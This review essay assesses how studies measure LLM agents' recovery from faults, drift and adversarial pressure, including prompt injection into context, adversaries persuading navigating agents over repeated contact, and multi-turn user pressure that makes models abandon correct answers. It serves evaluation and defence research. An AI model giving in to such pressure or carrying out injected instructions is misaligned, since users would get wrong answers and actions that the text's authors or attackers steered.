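*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) measures how long groups of cooperating agents take to recover from a fault. It adapts mean time to recovery, a measure engineers use for servers, by adding up the time needed to detect a fault, choose a remedy and carry it out. In the experiment, a small workflow ran 200 times on a collection of news articles. It flagged a fault when the article it retrieved matched the query too poorly, or occasionally at random. It then chose one of four remedies at random, with unequal probabilities: making a new plan, retrying the tool, rolling back to an earlier state or waiting for a person's approval. The median recovery took 6.21 seconds, ranging from 4.46 seconds for a retry to 12.22 seconds for human approval.

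Because Or simulated the delays for choosing and carrying out a remedy, these times are weak evidence of how fast real agents recover. All 200 runs also count as recovered, because timing stops when the remedy has finished, whether or not it worked. Like control lag, the measure leaves out attacks that no check detects.

Or's paper also understates how much time the workflow spent on correction. The workflow ran for 6.73 seconds between faults and took 6.21 seconds to recover. By Or's own formula, it worked normally for 6.73/(6.73 + 6.21) = 52% of the time, so correction took up almost half. The paper gives a figure of about 8% because it treats the recovery ratio, 1 − 6.21/6.73 = 0.077, as the share of running time spent on correction.

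*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has a better way of measuring recovery from failures. It uses 400 tasks built from simulated tools and runs each task once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. The faults are either temporary or permanent, and they make the tool return either an error message or a plausible but wrong value. The recovery rate is the share of runs in which the agent responded properly after meeting the fault, by retrying, finding another route, or giving up when no route existed.

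Zhu and colleagues also define a recovery cost, which compares the number of tool calls an agent used after the fault with the fewest possible. If four calls would have been enough and the agent succeeded with eight, the recovery cost is 0.5. Runs that fail the task score 1 and are included in the average. But runs that never encounter the fault are also included, with a score of 0, so an agent can lower its average just by encountering fewer faults.

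When the prompt warned of tool failures, the nine models recovered from 81% of the temporary faults that came with an error message, but only about 28% of those that came with a plausible wrong value. Across temporary and permanent faults, the gap averaged 37 points. General ability predicted recovery poorly. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success on clean tasks but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery.

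A plausible wrong value is like a prompt injection in one way: the agent has to doubt a tool's output without any error message. But the benchmark contains no malicious instructions, and its wrong values weren't chosen to pull the agent towards a different goal. It also gives credit for a sensible response to the fault, rather than for later behaviour that matches the agent's baseline.

### Recovery and success are different things

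Two agents can complete about the same share of tasks but differ greatly in how well they recover. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compared ten systems on 400 household tasks in a simulator. Two of them, Reflexion and CoPAL, succeeded on 56.3% and 55.8% of tasks, but their recovery overhead differed by a factor of 4.8. This measure covers extra planning, movement and risk, relative to clean runs at the same stage of the task, and scales them by the work still to be done.

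This cumulative cost can reveal damage that a success rate misses, such as several collisions before a robot finishes tidying. But it is summed only until the robot first returns to acceptable execution, so a robot that relapses soon afterwards can still get a low total for that first recovery. If the robot never returns, the sum has no natural end point.

*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies the link between recovery and success in agents that operate phone apps by tapping, swiping and typing. Its benchmark, GraceBench, maps each app as a set of screens connected by actions. It labels each step in a run as following a valid route, leaving it, returning to it or achieving nothing. Eleven models attempted 169 tasks on real phones under each of two sets of instructions, for a total of 3,718 runs.

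Timing only the successful returns is misleading because it hides how often an agent fails to return. Under detailed instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol returned from 56% of its deviations and GUI-Owl, a smaller, specialised model, returned from 82%, yet the average return took 1.7 steps for both. GraceBench also has a combined score that avoids this problem by giving zero to each deviation from which the agent did not return.

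Yet GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of the tasks and GUI-Owl only 17%. GUI-Owl left the route on a third of its steps, compared with an eighth for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had far more to recover from. The deviations may also have differed in how hard they were to recover from. A strong model that avoids the easy mistakes is left mainly with the hard ones, which lowers its recovery rate. Giving every agent the same planned disturbance removes much of this problem.

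Returning to the route within three steps of a deviation was associated with a task success rate about 10 percentage points higher, after controlling for the task, the model, the timing of the error and the progress made before it. This doesn't show that returning caused the success, because easier errors may be both quicker to undo and less harmful. Only 408 (31%) of the 1,301 runs that returned from every deviation completed the task, and 51% of successful runs contained a deviation or a loop. An evaluator who uses task success to measure recovery will therefore make errors in both directions.

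GraceBench's agents made their mistakes without an attacker, so "back on the route" is a reasonable definition of recovery there. That definition would be less reliable after an attack, because a planted instruction could still be in the context and affect later steps.

### Agents that resist at first

An evaluator can also stop observing too early when an agent seems never to have deviated. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) put 150 navigating agents and 100 adversaries on a simplified map of New York. The navigators had to reach a destination, while the adversaries tried to talk them into passing billboards on the way. The navigators turned down the immediate suggestion more than 90% of the time. Even so, in the most resistant of the ten retrained versions, 70.7% of them ended up at a billboard at some point.

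In a later analysis of 1,500 journeys, 84.6% of the navigators that initially rejected a malicious suggestion were manipulated before the journey ended. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have classified them all as safe. Repeated contact seems to explain much of this. After a single contact with an adversary, 56.6% of navigators reached a billboard, compared with 94.8% after several.

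These percentages may overstate the effect of persuasion. The score counts any visit to a billboard, even if the navigator would have passed it anyway, and longer journeys give navigators more chances both to meet adversaries and to pass billboards. Repeating the same journeys without adversaries would show how many visits were due to manipulation. All the navigators were also versions of one small model, Qwen3-4B.

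The adversaries in this simulation could keep talking, so a late failure may be a response to a new message rather than a delayed effect of the first. To tell which, an evaluator would have to stop all contact after the first refusal and follow the navigator and its clean twin to the end of the journey. If the navigator still went to the billboard more often than its twin, the first message would have had a delayed effect.

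## Does the deviation level off, and at what value?

After an attack, an agent might drift further from its goal with every turn, or the drift might level off. The level matters as much as whether the drift stops, because an agent can settle without recovering. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Drift No More?* that drift in long conversations levels off by itself and that reminders of the goal lower the level at which it settles.

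### A resting level for drift

Dongre and colleagues measured drift by comparing the probabilities that a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, assigned to every possible next token at each turn of the same conversation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, is the average logarithm of the ratio of the test model's probability to the reference model's, weighted by the test model's probability for each token. It is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical, and it has no upper limit. With only two possible tokens, if the test model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference model gave them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence would be about 1.76.

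They then proposed a rule for how D changes from turn to turn:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here η is random noise of limited size, δ is the effect of a reminder, and g is the systematic tendency to drift. If g is positive when D is low and negative when D is high, it acts as a restoring force. D then fluctuates around an equilibrium, the level at which its expected change is zero.

Dongre and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. At each turn, it received a new instruction that conflicted with these rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. The task lasted eight turns, with reminders of the rules at turns 3 and 6.

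The second task used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent with tools deals with a simulated customer. The test model played the customer and had to keep to an assigned goal and character, with reminders at turns 4 and 7. No attacker was involved, but the customer could still drift. In one dialogue it gave its date of birth, which it had been instructed to withhold.

In τ-bench, the average divergence without reminders was between 5.8 and 6.9 for three models that are now very old: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. It stayed within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns. Reminders lowered the average by 6 to 12%. Another model, o1, rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply fitted the customer's goal and character. Reminders raised these ratings from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4, an increase of 16 to 27%. The similarity in meaning between the test model's replies and the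 reference's fell slightly for two of the three models.

### What the fitted slopes mean

To show that a restoring force was at work, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + b·D

They took a negative slope b as evidence of a restoring force, and −a/b, where the line crosses zero, as the equilibrium. All six slopes were negative. But if we add D(t) to both sides, the line becomes

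D(t+1) = a + (1 + b)·D(t)

so 1 + b is the carry-over, here for deviations from the equilibrium.

| Test model | Reminders | Slope b | Carry-over 1 + b | Fitted equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
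| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

Most of the slopes are close to −1, as they would be for independent random numbers. When rolling a die, for example, the roll after a six is on average 2.5 lower, and the roll after a one is on average 2.5 higher. Plotting the change against the current roll gives a slope of −1 and an "equilibrium" of 3.5, but no force pulls the die towards 3.5. GPT-4.1 has a slope of −0.957 even though it is also the reference, so in its case there was hardly any drift for a force to correct.

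Medical researchers have argued over the same kind of slope, because stroke patients who start with worse scores tend to improve more. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* (Chong, Wang and Stinear, 2023) explains that when first and second scores are unrelated, the change between them has a slope of −1 against the first score and a correlation of about −0.71. The line then accounts for about 0.5 of the variation in the change, which is the square of that correlation. In Dongre and colleagues' fits without reminders, this share is 0.494 for both GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B.

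Chong and colleagues nevertheless defend such analyses. A slope of −1 for the change is equivalent to a slope of zero between the first score and the second, so they consider the analysis valid if it is interpreted correctly. Under that interpretation, the fits show that the divergence in one turn barely predicts the divergence in the next. A restoring force strong enough to undo every deviation within one turn would produce this pattern, but so would the absence of any force. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter would have to push the model well away from its usual level and watch what happens.

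If the carry-over were near zero, an attacked agent's deviation would nearly vanish one turn after the pressure ended. But measurement noise can make the carry-over look smaller than it is. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, a medical statistics paper, describes this bias in studies of blood pressure. If half of the variation in the measured deviation were noise, a true carry-over of 0.9 would appear as 0.45.

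The fits also rest on very little data. The reported rank correlations are all multiples of 1/28, as they would be for seven pairs of consecutive turns, so each line seems to have only seven points. This matters most for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, whose estimated carry-over of −1.44 is probably just a poor estimate. If it were right, reminders would have made the model unstable. A deviation of 1 would become −1.4, then 2.1, −3.0 and 4.3, moving the model further and further from its "equilibrium" of 17.6. With seven points, the usual 95% interval for the fitted slope runs from about −5 to slightly above zero. Dongre and colleagues report that their own intervals, from resampling whole conversations, all stay below zero, but independent noise would also give negative slopes.

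With reminders, the fitted equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift. The fitted values for the Llama models also match the scale of the rewriting task, not that of τ-bench, where divergence was below 7. The evidence for an equilibrium therefore appears to come from a different task than the clearest evidence that reminders help.

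### A bound that turns negative

Dongre and colleagues also give a limit on how far D can be from its equilibrium D*:

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λᵗ·|D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

Here λ is a carry-over factor between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible noise and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. The first term fades with time. If the reminders are stronger than the noise, the second term is negative, so the upper bound on the distance eventually falls below zero, which is impossible. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ̄ = 2, the bound approaches −2.

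A steady reminder shifts the equilibrium by δ̄/(1 − λ), and the noise continues around the new level, so it is a mistake to treat the reminder as cancelling noise. In the example, the equilibrium falls by 4 and D stays within 2 of it in the long run. *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics* (Wu, Yu and Yin, 2026) gives a correct bound for a loop without reminders. In the same symbols, the expected distance from the resting point is at most λᵗ times the initial distance plus ε(1 − λᵗ)/(1 − λ). This bound can't be negative.

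This error is easy to fix, and Dongre and colleagues present their bound as an aid to interpretation, not a universal law. More seriously, D* isn't a deviation from a clean baseline. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 would presumably give different probabilities even if no instructions conflicted. The rewriting task included the conflicting instructions both with and without reminders, so we can't tell how much of the 15 is drift and how much is a permanent difference between the two models.

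Two of Dongre and colleagues' findings still hold. Divergence did not grow out of control over the short conversations they tested, and reminders improved the τ-bench averages for all three models. But a lower average doesn't necessarily mean that divergence settles at a lower level. For Qwen 2 7B, reminders reduced average divergence from 6.82 to 6.38. A ten-turn conversation would show the same reduction if divergence fell to 4.6 in two turns and stayed at 6.82 in the other eight. Dongre and colleagues also note that drift sometimes resumed after a reminder.

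### Longer conversations

A larger study, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), found this kind of temporary effect. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, four judge models rated the student's symptoms every four turns on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end.

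All the corrections slowed this drift, but none stopped it. After the eighth turn, when corrections could begin, a two-sentence reminder slowed the decline by 22 to 27%, and repeating the full description of the student slowed it by 35 to 38%. The most effective correction slowed it by 87%. It used a separate model to compare the current ratings with those from the first four turns and write an instruction about the behaviours that had changed.

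The software showed each correction to the model for one reply and then removed it. With fixed reminders, the score fell by an average of 0.55 points in four-turn intervals that contained a reminder and 4.77 points in those that did not. The difference is partly due to timing, because the intervals without reminders include the steep early fall. Even so, the reminders seem to have repeatedly interrupted the decline for a short time rather than stabilized the score at a new level.

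Leins and colleagues do not think their result directly contradicts an equilibrium. They compared each student with its own early behaviour, while Dongre and colleagues compared one model with another. A customer-service agent's questions may also keep reminding a simulated customer of its goal, whereas the friend's later messages did not restate that the student has ADHD. The decline may have been approaching a limit too, since the reported figures imply a fall of roughly 8 points between the first two ratings and about 2.4 points per rating after that. The scale ends at zero, so the fall has to stop, but a student that settled near zero would have lost almost every trait it was supposed to show.

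Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found a deviation that levelled off much sooner. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals. They judged each item in a fresh conversation, which served as the baseline, and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly mixed. These earlier verdicts changed a model's usual verdict in 15.3% of comparisons. Verdict probabilities shifted by about five percentage points on average, and the shift was no larger after 50 turns than after five.

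The deviation looks like a steady-state error, since the history that causes it stays in the context. Temkit did not test histories shorter than five turns, so the deviation may have levelled off before then. It didn't level off completely in every model. In a follow-up on code review with Llama 3.2 3B, the probability of a yes rose by 0.04 or 0.13 between five turns and 50, depending on the history.

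The one-variable model can fit either result by changing the carry-over, because a higher carry-over makes the deviation level off later. The two results therefore give the model little support. It would have more support if someone first estimated the carry-over and then used that estimate to predict the level correctly.

### Starting from the wrong answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, made such a prediction and also ran the test that Dongre and colleagues' data lack, starting the loop far from its resting level. A model answers a question, sees its answer and is asked the question again, for several rounds. Let p be the chance that a correct answer stays correct and q the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. The accuracy then follows

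A(t+1) = p·A(t) + q·(1 − A(t))

so the carry-over is p − q, and the accuracy settles at q/(1 − p + q). If p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the carry-over is 0.7 and the resting level is 67%. A model that starts with every answer wrong improves to 20%, 34% and 44%. A model that starts with every answer right falls to 90%, 83% and 78%. Both end at 67%, so repeated checking helps the first and harms the second.

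Yang and colleagues estimated p and q from a single round, and the predicted curves closely matched the next rounds across eight older models and eight datasets. They then replaced Llama 3 8B's first answers so that its initial accuracy was 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Accuracy converged to the same value every time. This is much better evidence of a restoring tendency than a regression on small fluctuations, because they moved the starting point themselves.

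The result is encouraging because even a model whose first answers were all wrong returned to its usual accuracy. But the loop passed on only the latest answer, whereas an attacked agent usually keeps the conversation that led to its mistake, so it may not recover as easily.

The average can also hide questions on which the model settles on the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues' equation applies to each question separately, with its own p and q. If, on some question, a model abandons a correct answer half of the time but corrects a wrong one only 2% of the time, it ends up right in about 4% of rounds. That level is stable, so more rounds of checking won't improve it.

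### Stable but wrong

A loop can be stable and still settle at the wrong value. In a linear loop, the carry-over determines whether and how quickly a deviation fades, while a separate constant, which an engineer can change independently, determines where the loop settles.

Sometimes a loop settles in a good state. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each, showing it only the title and the current version each time. With sampling randomness at its minimum, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the last only 0.03%. Every abstract came back unchanged at some point, after 2.6 rounds on average, which makes that version a fixed point of the loop.

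These fixed points were not perfectly stable, since four of the abstracts changed again in the final round. With ordinary sampling, the edits shrank by about 60% per round towards a floor of 0.7% of the text. A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared versions of ten abstracts and preferred the final version every time.

The revisions stopped because the model had reached a text it preferred, and here its preference agreed with the judge's. But the prompt also required GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim and number, so if an attacker had put a false number into the first draft, the loop would presumably have kept it, polished the sentence around it, and settled just as quickly. The shrinking edits also don't prove that different drafts of one abstract would converge on the same text. Wu, Yu and Yin point out that showing this would require starting from several drafts and measuring whether they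 grow more alike.

In *False Fixed Points*, Okutomi (2025) looked for wrong answers that are stable in this way. Okutomi added slight random noise to the inputs of three small open-weight models and measured how far their internal activations moved. The activations moved 0.4 to 6.1% more for confidently wrong answers than for confidently correct ones. Any difference was within 10% either way for two models, and the result for the third was inconclusive, so confident errors were not clearly easier to disturb. This doesn't show that they would survive a conversation, because the noise was small and no user argued against the answers.

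Prompting the models to criticise themselves made their activations less sensitive to noise, whether or not their answers were correct. In a related test on 532 factual questions, GPT-4.1 mini gave a confident wrong answer 21% of the time when it had to answer. When it could check itself and decline, this fell to 6%, mainly because it answered only 57% of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only from 64% to 67%. Declining is useful when a wrong action would be harmful, even though it doesn't give the model the right answer.

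Reflecting on its own plan can also fail to bring an agent back on course. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, followed 217 runs with malicious steps in their plans over ten rounds of reflection, and none returned to a clean plan. Some settled on a corrupted plan, while in many the plan kept changing. But the attack was renewed after each revision, so we can't tell from these runs whether the agents would have recovered once it ended.

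## Does the deviation last because the adversarial text stays in the context?

After a user stops pressing a false claim, the claim usually stays in the transcript, and the model reads it again before every later reply. The claim may therefore still act as a constant disturbance d. If a fraction a of the deviation carries over from each turn to the next, the deviation would then level off at d/(1 − a) instead of fading.

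A request to ignore the claim also stays in the transcript. It adds a correction u, so the deviation would settle at (d − u)/(1 − a). With a = 0.6, d = 0.2 and u = 0.12, the deviation would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Deleting the claim would set d to zero, and the deviation would then decay to zero.

An agent may stay off course because the adversarial text is still in its context, or because the effect of an earlier shock is fading slowly. An evaluator has to leave the text in place and wait, or delete it and see what changes, to tell which is happening.

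### Nine ways to take back a false claim

Shnaidman tried deletion and several milder remedies on seven open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 harder questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. For each question, Shnaidman randomly chose one wrong answer in advance. The user argued for that answer in three messages, beginning with "I think the answer might be" and ending with "The correct answer is definitely".

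Shnaidman read the probability of each option letter directly from the model, so random sampling played no part. The hysteresis gap for the wrong answer w is

gap = p(w after the recovery operation) − p(w in a clean context)

Across the 14 pairings of a model with a question set, the wrong answer had an average probability of 0.10 in a clean context, about 0.85 after the strongest pressure and 0.40 after the user asked for a reset. The reset therefore removed about three fifths of the deviation, leaving a gap of 0.30 from the clean context.

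| Operation | What the model reads before it answers again | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | Full history and a request to ignore the user's preference | 2 of 14 |
| Retraction | Full history and the user's admission of being wrong | 2 of 14 |
| System reset | Full history and a system-level warning about user pressure | 2 of 14 |
| Self-verification | Full history and an instruction to check the answer first | 3 of 14 |
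| Neutral summary | A short note that the user's claims are not verified evidence | 11 of 14 |
| Factual reconstruction | The question, with user claims marked as excluded | 12 of 14 |
| Context truncation | The reset request and the question only | 14 of 14 |
| Fresh context | The question only | 14 of 14 |
| Trusted evidence | Full history and text that supports the correct answer | Not counted |

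A pair counts as restored only if the gap is within 0.025 of zero, accuracy is at most 0.01 below its clean level, and three other averages are close to their clean values.

These criteria understate how useful the ordinary reset was. On TruthfulQA, it brought four of the seven models to within 0.06 of their clean probability for the wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave that answer a lower probability than before the pressure. Based on the published gaps and accuracies, at most one pair meets all five criteria after an ordinary reset, so the count of two probably includes Llama's negative gap. The reset did much worse on MMLU-Pro, leaving gaps between 0.18 and 0.73. After the reset, Mistral 7B, for example, got wrong 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions that it had answered correctly in a clean context.

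A fresh context is guaranteed a perfect score because its prompt is identical to the one that defines the clean baseline. The score is therefore only a check that the software works.

Neither the summary nor the reconstruction repeats the user's claim, so the two or three failures presumably come from the changed wording. If so, the criteria can fail a model even when no trace of the attack is left in its context. Both texts were fixed templates. If a harness had a model write the summary instead, the false claim might remain in it.

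### What the controls rule out

To test whether a long conversation could cause the gap whatever its content, Shnaidman replaced the pressure with neutral messages over the same number of turns. The average gap was then −0.007. When the user instead insisted on the *correct* answer, the model gave it a probability of 0.755 after the reset, so confident repetition isn't harmful in itself.

The pressure also worked on wrong answers that the models were unlikely to give without it. For the least plausible third of wrong answers, the average probability rose from 0.0001 in a clean context to 0.23 after pressure and a reset.

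Another control tested how far a mere mention goes:

| What came before the reset | Gap |
|---|---|
| A remark that some people mention the wrong answer | 0.165 |
| A statement that the answer is unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
| A quotation of the claim, with a warning not to treat it as evidence | 0.046 |
| Three messages of pressure | 0.303 |

Pressure had the largest effect, but even a sentence calling an answer wrong made that answer more likely. This is a problem for any defence that keeps the attacker's text and labels it.

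Finally, Shnaidman tested the smallest Qwen model by moving the answers to different letters after the pressure. The model chose the old letter about as often as chance would predict, but on TruthfulQA it still chose the user's answer under its new letter 55% of the time, compared with 73% without the shuffle. So most of the effect followed the answer's meaning, and some depended on the answer keeping its position.

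### Deleting the pressure turn by turn

On five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the three pressure messages one at a time, strongest first, and kept the reset request each time. The mean gap was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 with one message removed, 0.278 with two removed, and 0.001 with all three removed.

The one-variable model gets the direction and the end point right, since less adversarial text means a smaller d and no text means d is zero. It is less accurate for the steps between. If each message added its own effect, as a linear model requires, the strongest would account for 0.054 of the gap, the middle one for 0.130 and the weakest for 0.277. It would be strange if "I think the answer might be" had five times the effect of "The correct answer is definitely". More likely, the messages' effects overlap, so that one message produces most of the gap and the others add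 little, partly because a probability can't rise above 1. Shnaidman always removed the latest and strongest messages first, so we don't know how large the gap would be if only the strongest message remained.

This is a problem for a harness that filters its context, because removing the most blatant message eliminated only 12% of the gap, and the hesitant suggestion remaining at the end was enough to sustain 60% of it.

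### Correcting without deleting

Shnaidman also kept the whole history and added a block of trusted evidence, built automatically from the benchmark's reference material or its correct answers. Accuracy across all 14 pairs was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after an ordinary reset. The share of questions on which the models preferred the user's wrong answer fell from 41.2% to 4.3%.

In the equation, d is still there but u is now larger, so the average gap fell to −0.055. This shows that a deviation can disappear while its cause stays in the context, and that deletion isn't the only remedy.

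However, the experiment does not show that the models returned to their baseline. On MMLU-Pro they averaged only about 37% without any pressure and reached 90% with the evidence, which more or less contained the answer. A deployed agent has no answer key, so the experiment is best read as an upper limit on what a correction can achieve while the adversarial text stays in the context.

### The user's words or the model's own?

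Wiping the history removes the model's own concessions along with the user's claims, and Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiments cannot separate their effects. Nothing was left to carry over after the wipe, so the return to a gap of 0.001 doesn't show that the carry-over a is small.

In the mention-only controls, the model had conceded nothing before the reset, and the gap was at most 0.165, about half the gap after real pressure. The difference may arise because the model made concessions under real pressure, or because a passing remark is weaker than an argument.

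A cleaner test would delete only one side of the conversation. Researchers have done this for conversations without an attacker. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares models with and without access to their own past replies, and finds that those replies contaminated about 14% of turns. According to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), omitting a model's past replies recovers much of the accuracy lost when a user reveals a task bit by bit. The model's own words are therefore a plausible second cause of the lasting deviation, and the model may stay off course in a recovery test that removes only the attacker's text.

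Shnaidman's setting is also narrow. The models are small and old by late-2026 standards, the questions are multiple choice, and the pressure follows a template. Exploratory runs with open-ended answers gave weaker and more variable results.

The most important missing evidence for testing the hypothesis is how the error changes over time. Shnaidman scored one answer after each recovery operation, so the 0.30 could be a steady-state error or an error that was still shrinking.

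### Does it fade if nobody deletes it?

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tracked the effects of injected text over ten turns. On Llama 3.1 8B, an injected preference or instruction still shaped the model's behaviour in all ten runs at turn 10. The effect of an injected persona fell from 90% of runs to 10%, and the model had corrected injected false facts by turn 10. Two Qwen models kept the false facts throughout.

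The lasting preferences and instructions fit a constant disturbance well, although ten runs per condition is very few. The persona doesn't fit, because it faded. If the injected text stayed in place, as it would in a system prompt, the same text can have less effect as the conversation grows, perhaps because the model has more of its own ordinary replies to imitate. These results suggest that retained text *can* act as a constant disturbance, but not that it always does.

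Kaplanski tested retention more directly by changing how much of the past text a loop keeps. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini continued a text for 30 steps, reading the accumulated text before each one. At step 15, Kaplanski injected a passage from another run, chosen to look like a natural continuation. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, sorted the recent text at each step into one of 12 clusters.

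A run counted as a lasting escape if it changed cluster at the injection and was still outside its original cluster at the end. The loop had no goal or right answers, so an escape is only a lasting change in the text, not an error. The stochastic floor of about 35% shows that such texts drift considerably on their own.

Kaplanski compared a loop that kept only the last 12,000 characters with one that kept everything:

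| Injected tokens | Lasting escape, clipped history | Lasting escape, full history |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36% | 53% |
| 600 | Not tested | 69% |
| 1,500 | Not tested | 79% |
| 3,000 | Not tested | 78% |

The fair test of memory's effect is to compare the 36% with the 53%, both at 400 tokens, because the 79% comes from a larger injection that was tried only in the loop with the full history. The 36% may be too high. In another breakdown of 200 clipped runs at that dose, 69 changed cluster at the injection and 13 of those returned, which leaves 56, or 28%. Kaplanski also doesn't subtract a floor for lasting escapes, so some of them would have happened without the injection. This makes the absolute figures less reliable but affects the comparison less, because chance affected both loops.

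With the full history, the change showed no sign of fading. Kaplanski extended the runs with large injections by another 50 steps. At step 29, 51% of the runs with a 1,500-token injection were in the cluster to which the injection had moved them, and at step 79, 53% were. The clusters at those steps reflect only the last 4,000 characters, all written by the model by then, so the result wasn't just an effect of including the injected passage in the measurement. This is the best evidence here against slow fading, at least for a model that was already old when Kaplanski tested it.

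### When the text is gone but the change remains

Kaplanski also ran loops in which each new output replaces the whole text, as in an agent that keeps only its latest summary. At each step, the model either paraphrased the text or summarised and negated it. When the injected passage replaced the model's output, 90 to 98% of runs ended in a different cluster from the matching undisturbed runs. When the model received the passage as input for one step and its own output then became the next text, only 12 to 32% did.

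The overwriting attack's near-total success is partly a matter of definition, as Kaplanski points out, since the injected passage is the loop's next state. But the result still limits the hypothesis, because the attacker's exact words were in the context for only one step and the change lasted until the end of the run. None of the old text remained to bring the loop back, and each paraphrase carried the new content into the next. In the equation, this is one large shock with a carry-over near 1 and no continuing push.

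Loops that keep their history behaved differently in the same test. When an injected 200-token passage stayed in the text, 70% of runs ended away from the matching runs without the injection. When the model saw the passage for only one step, 36% did, which is about the rate expected from randomness alone. The reply the model wrote while it could see the passage stayed in the text, but it seems to have carried little of the effect. That points to the injected words as the main cause in this loop. However, there were only 50 runs per condition, and the model was continuing a story, so the result may not apply to a model that concedes an argument.

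So retained adversarial text is enough to make a deviation last, but a deviation can also last without it. The rest of the context matters too, because the untouched part of the history pulls the model back towards its baseline.

### Forgetting is not feedback

In the clipped loop, the injected passage dropped out of the context 10 to 15 steps after it arrived, and many runs drifted back toward their original course. On a plot, the deviation could rise, peak and fall just as it would if a controller were correcting a disturbance.

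However, the clipping removed the oldest text on a schedule set by the length of the window and the length of each step. It would have done the same if the run had never gone off course, because no part of the loop measured an error. Suppose that an adversarial message stays in the window for 12 turns and adds 0.2 to the deviation in each, and that 0.6 of the deviation carries over from one turn to the next. The deviation climbs to about 0.5 and stays there until the message drops out, then falls below 0.05 five turns later. If the attacker repeats the message every ten turns, a copy is always in the window and the deviation never falls. A feedback controller would have started to correct in the first few turns, and more strongly for a larger deviation.

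Clipping also removes the oldest text first, whether it is an attack or a legitimate instruction. By steps 25 to 30 of Kaplanski's loop, the opening prompt had gone as well. Everything written before an attack leaves the window before the attack does, so an agent whose task is in the user's first message would for a while have the attacker's instruction in its context but not the task. Many harnesses avoid this by pinning the system prompt or the task, but that requires someone to decide what to keep, in addition to clipping.

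Kaplanski notes that a loop which drops earlier text from its context is harder to redirect for long, but also harder to correct once it has drifted, because the correction drops out too.

### Newer models

No study yet seems to have directly tested whether the frontier models of late 2026 recover when the adversarial pressure stops but the text stays in the context. Two studies from September 2026 cover parts of this question.

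Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, show that the pressure still works. A language model played a mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns, adapting each message to the last reply. On 100 questions with a false premise, the share on which the tested model endorsed the premise or had failed to correct it at the outset was as follows:

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
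| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

Each conversation ended as soon as the model gave in, so the results don't show what would have happened if the user had then withdrawn the claim. However, when DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in, its written reasoning still contained the correct fact 83% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 50% of the cases in which it wrote any reasoning. If a model still has the right answer when it concedes, it may need only a reason to use that answer in order to recover.

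Anyone who repeats Shnaidman's experiment on such models will probably need stronger pressure, because the experiment can test whether a model returns to its baseline only if the model first leaves it. A fixed script with four follow-ups moved DeepSeek V4 Pro on only 20% of the questions, while the adaptive user moved it on 50% over the same number of turns.

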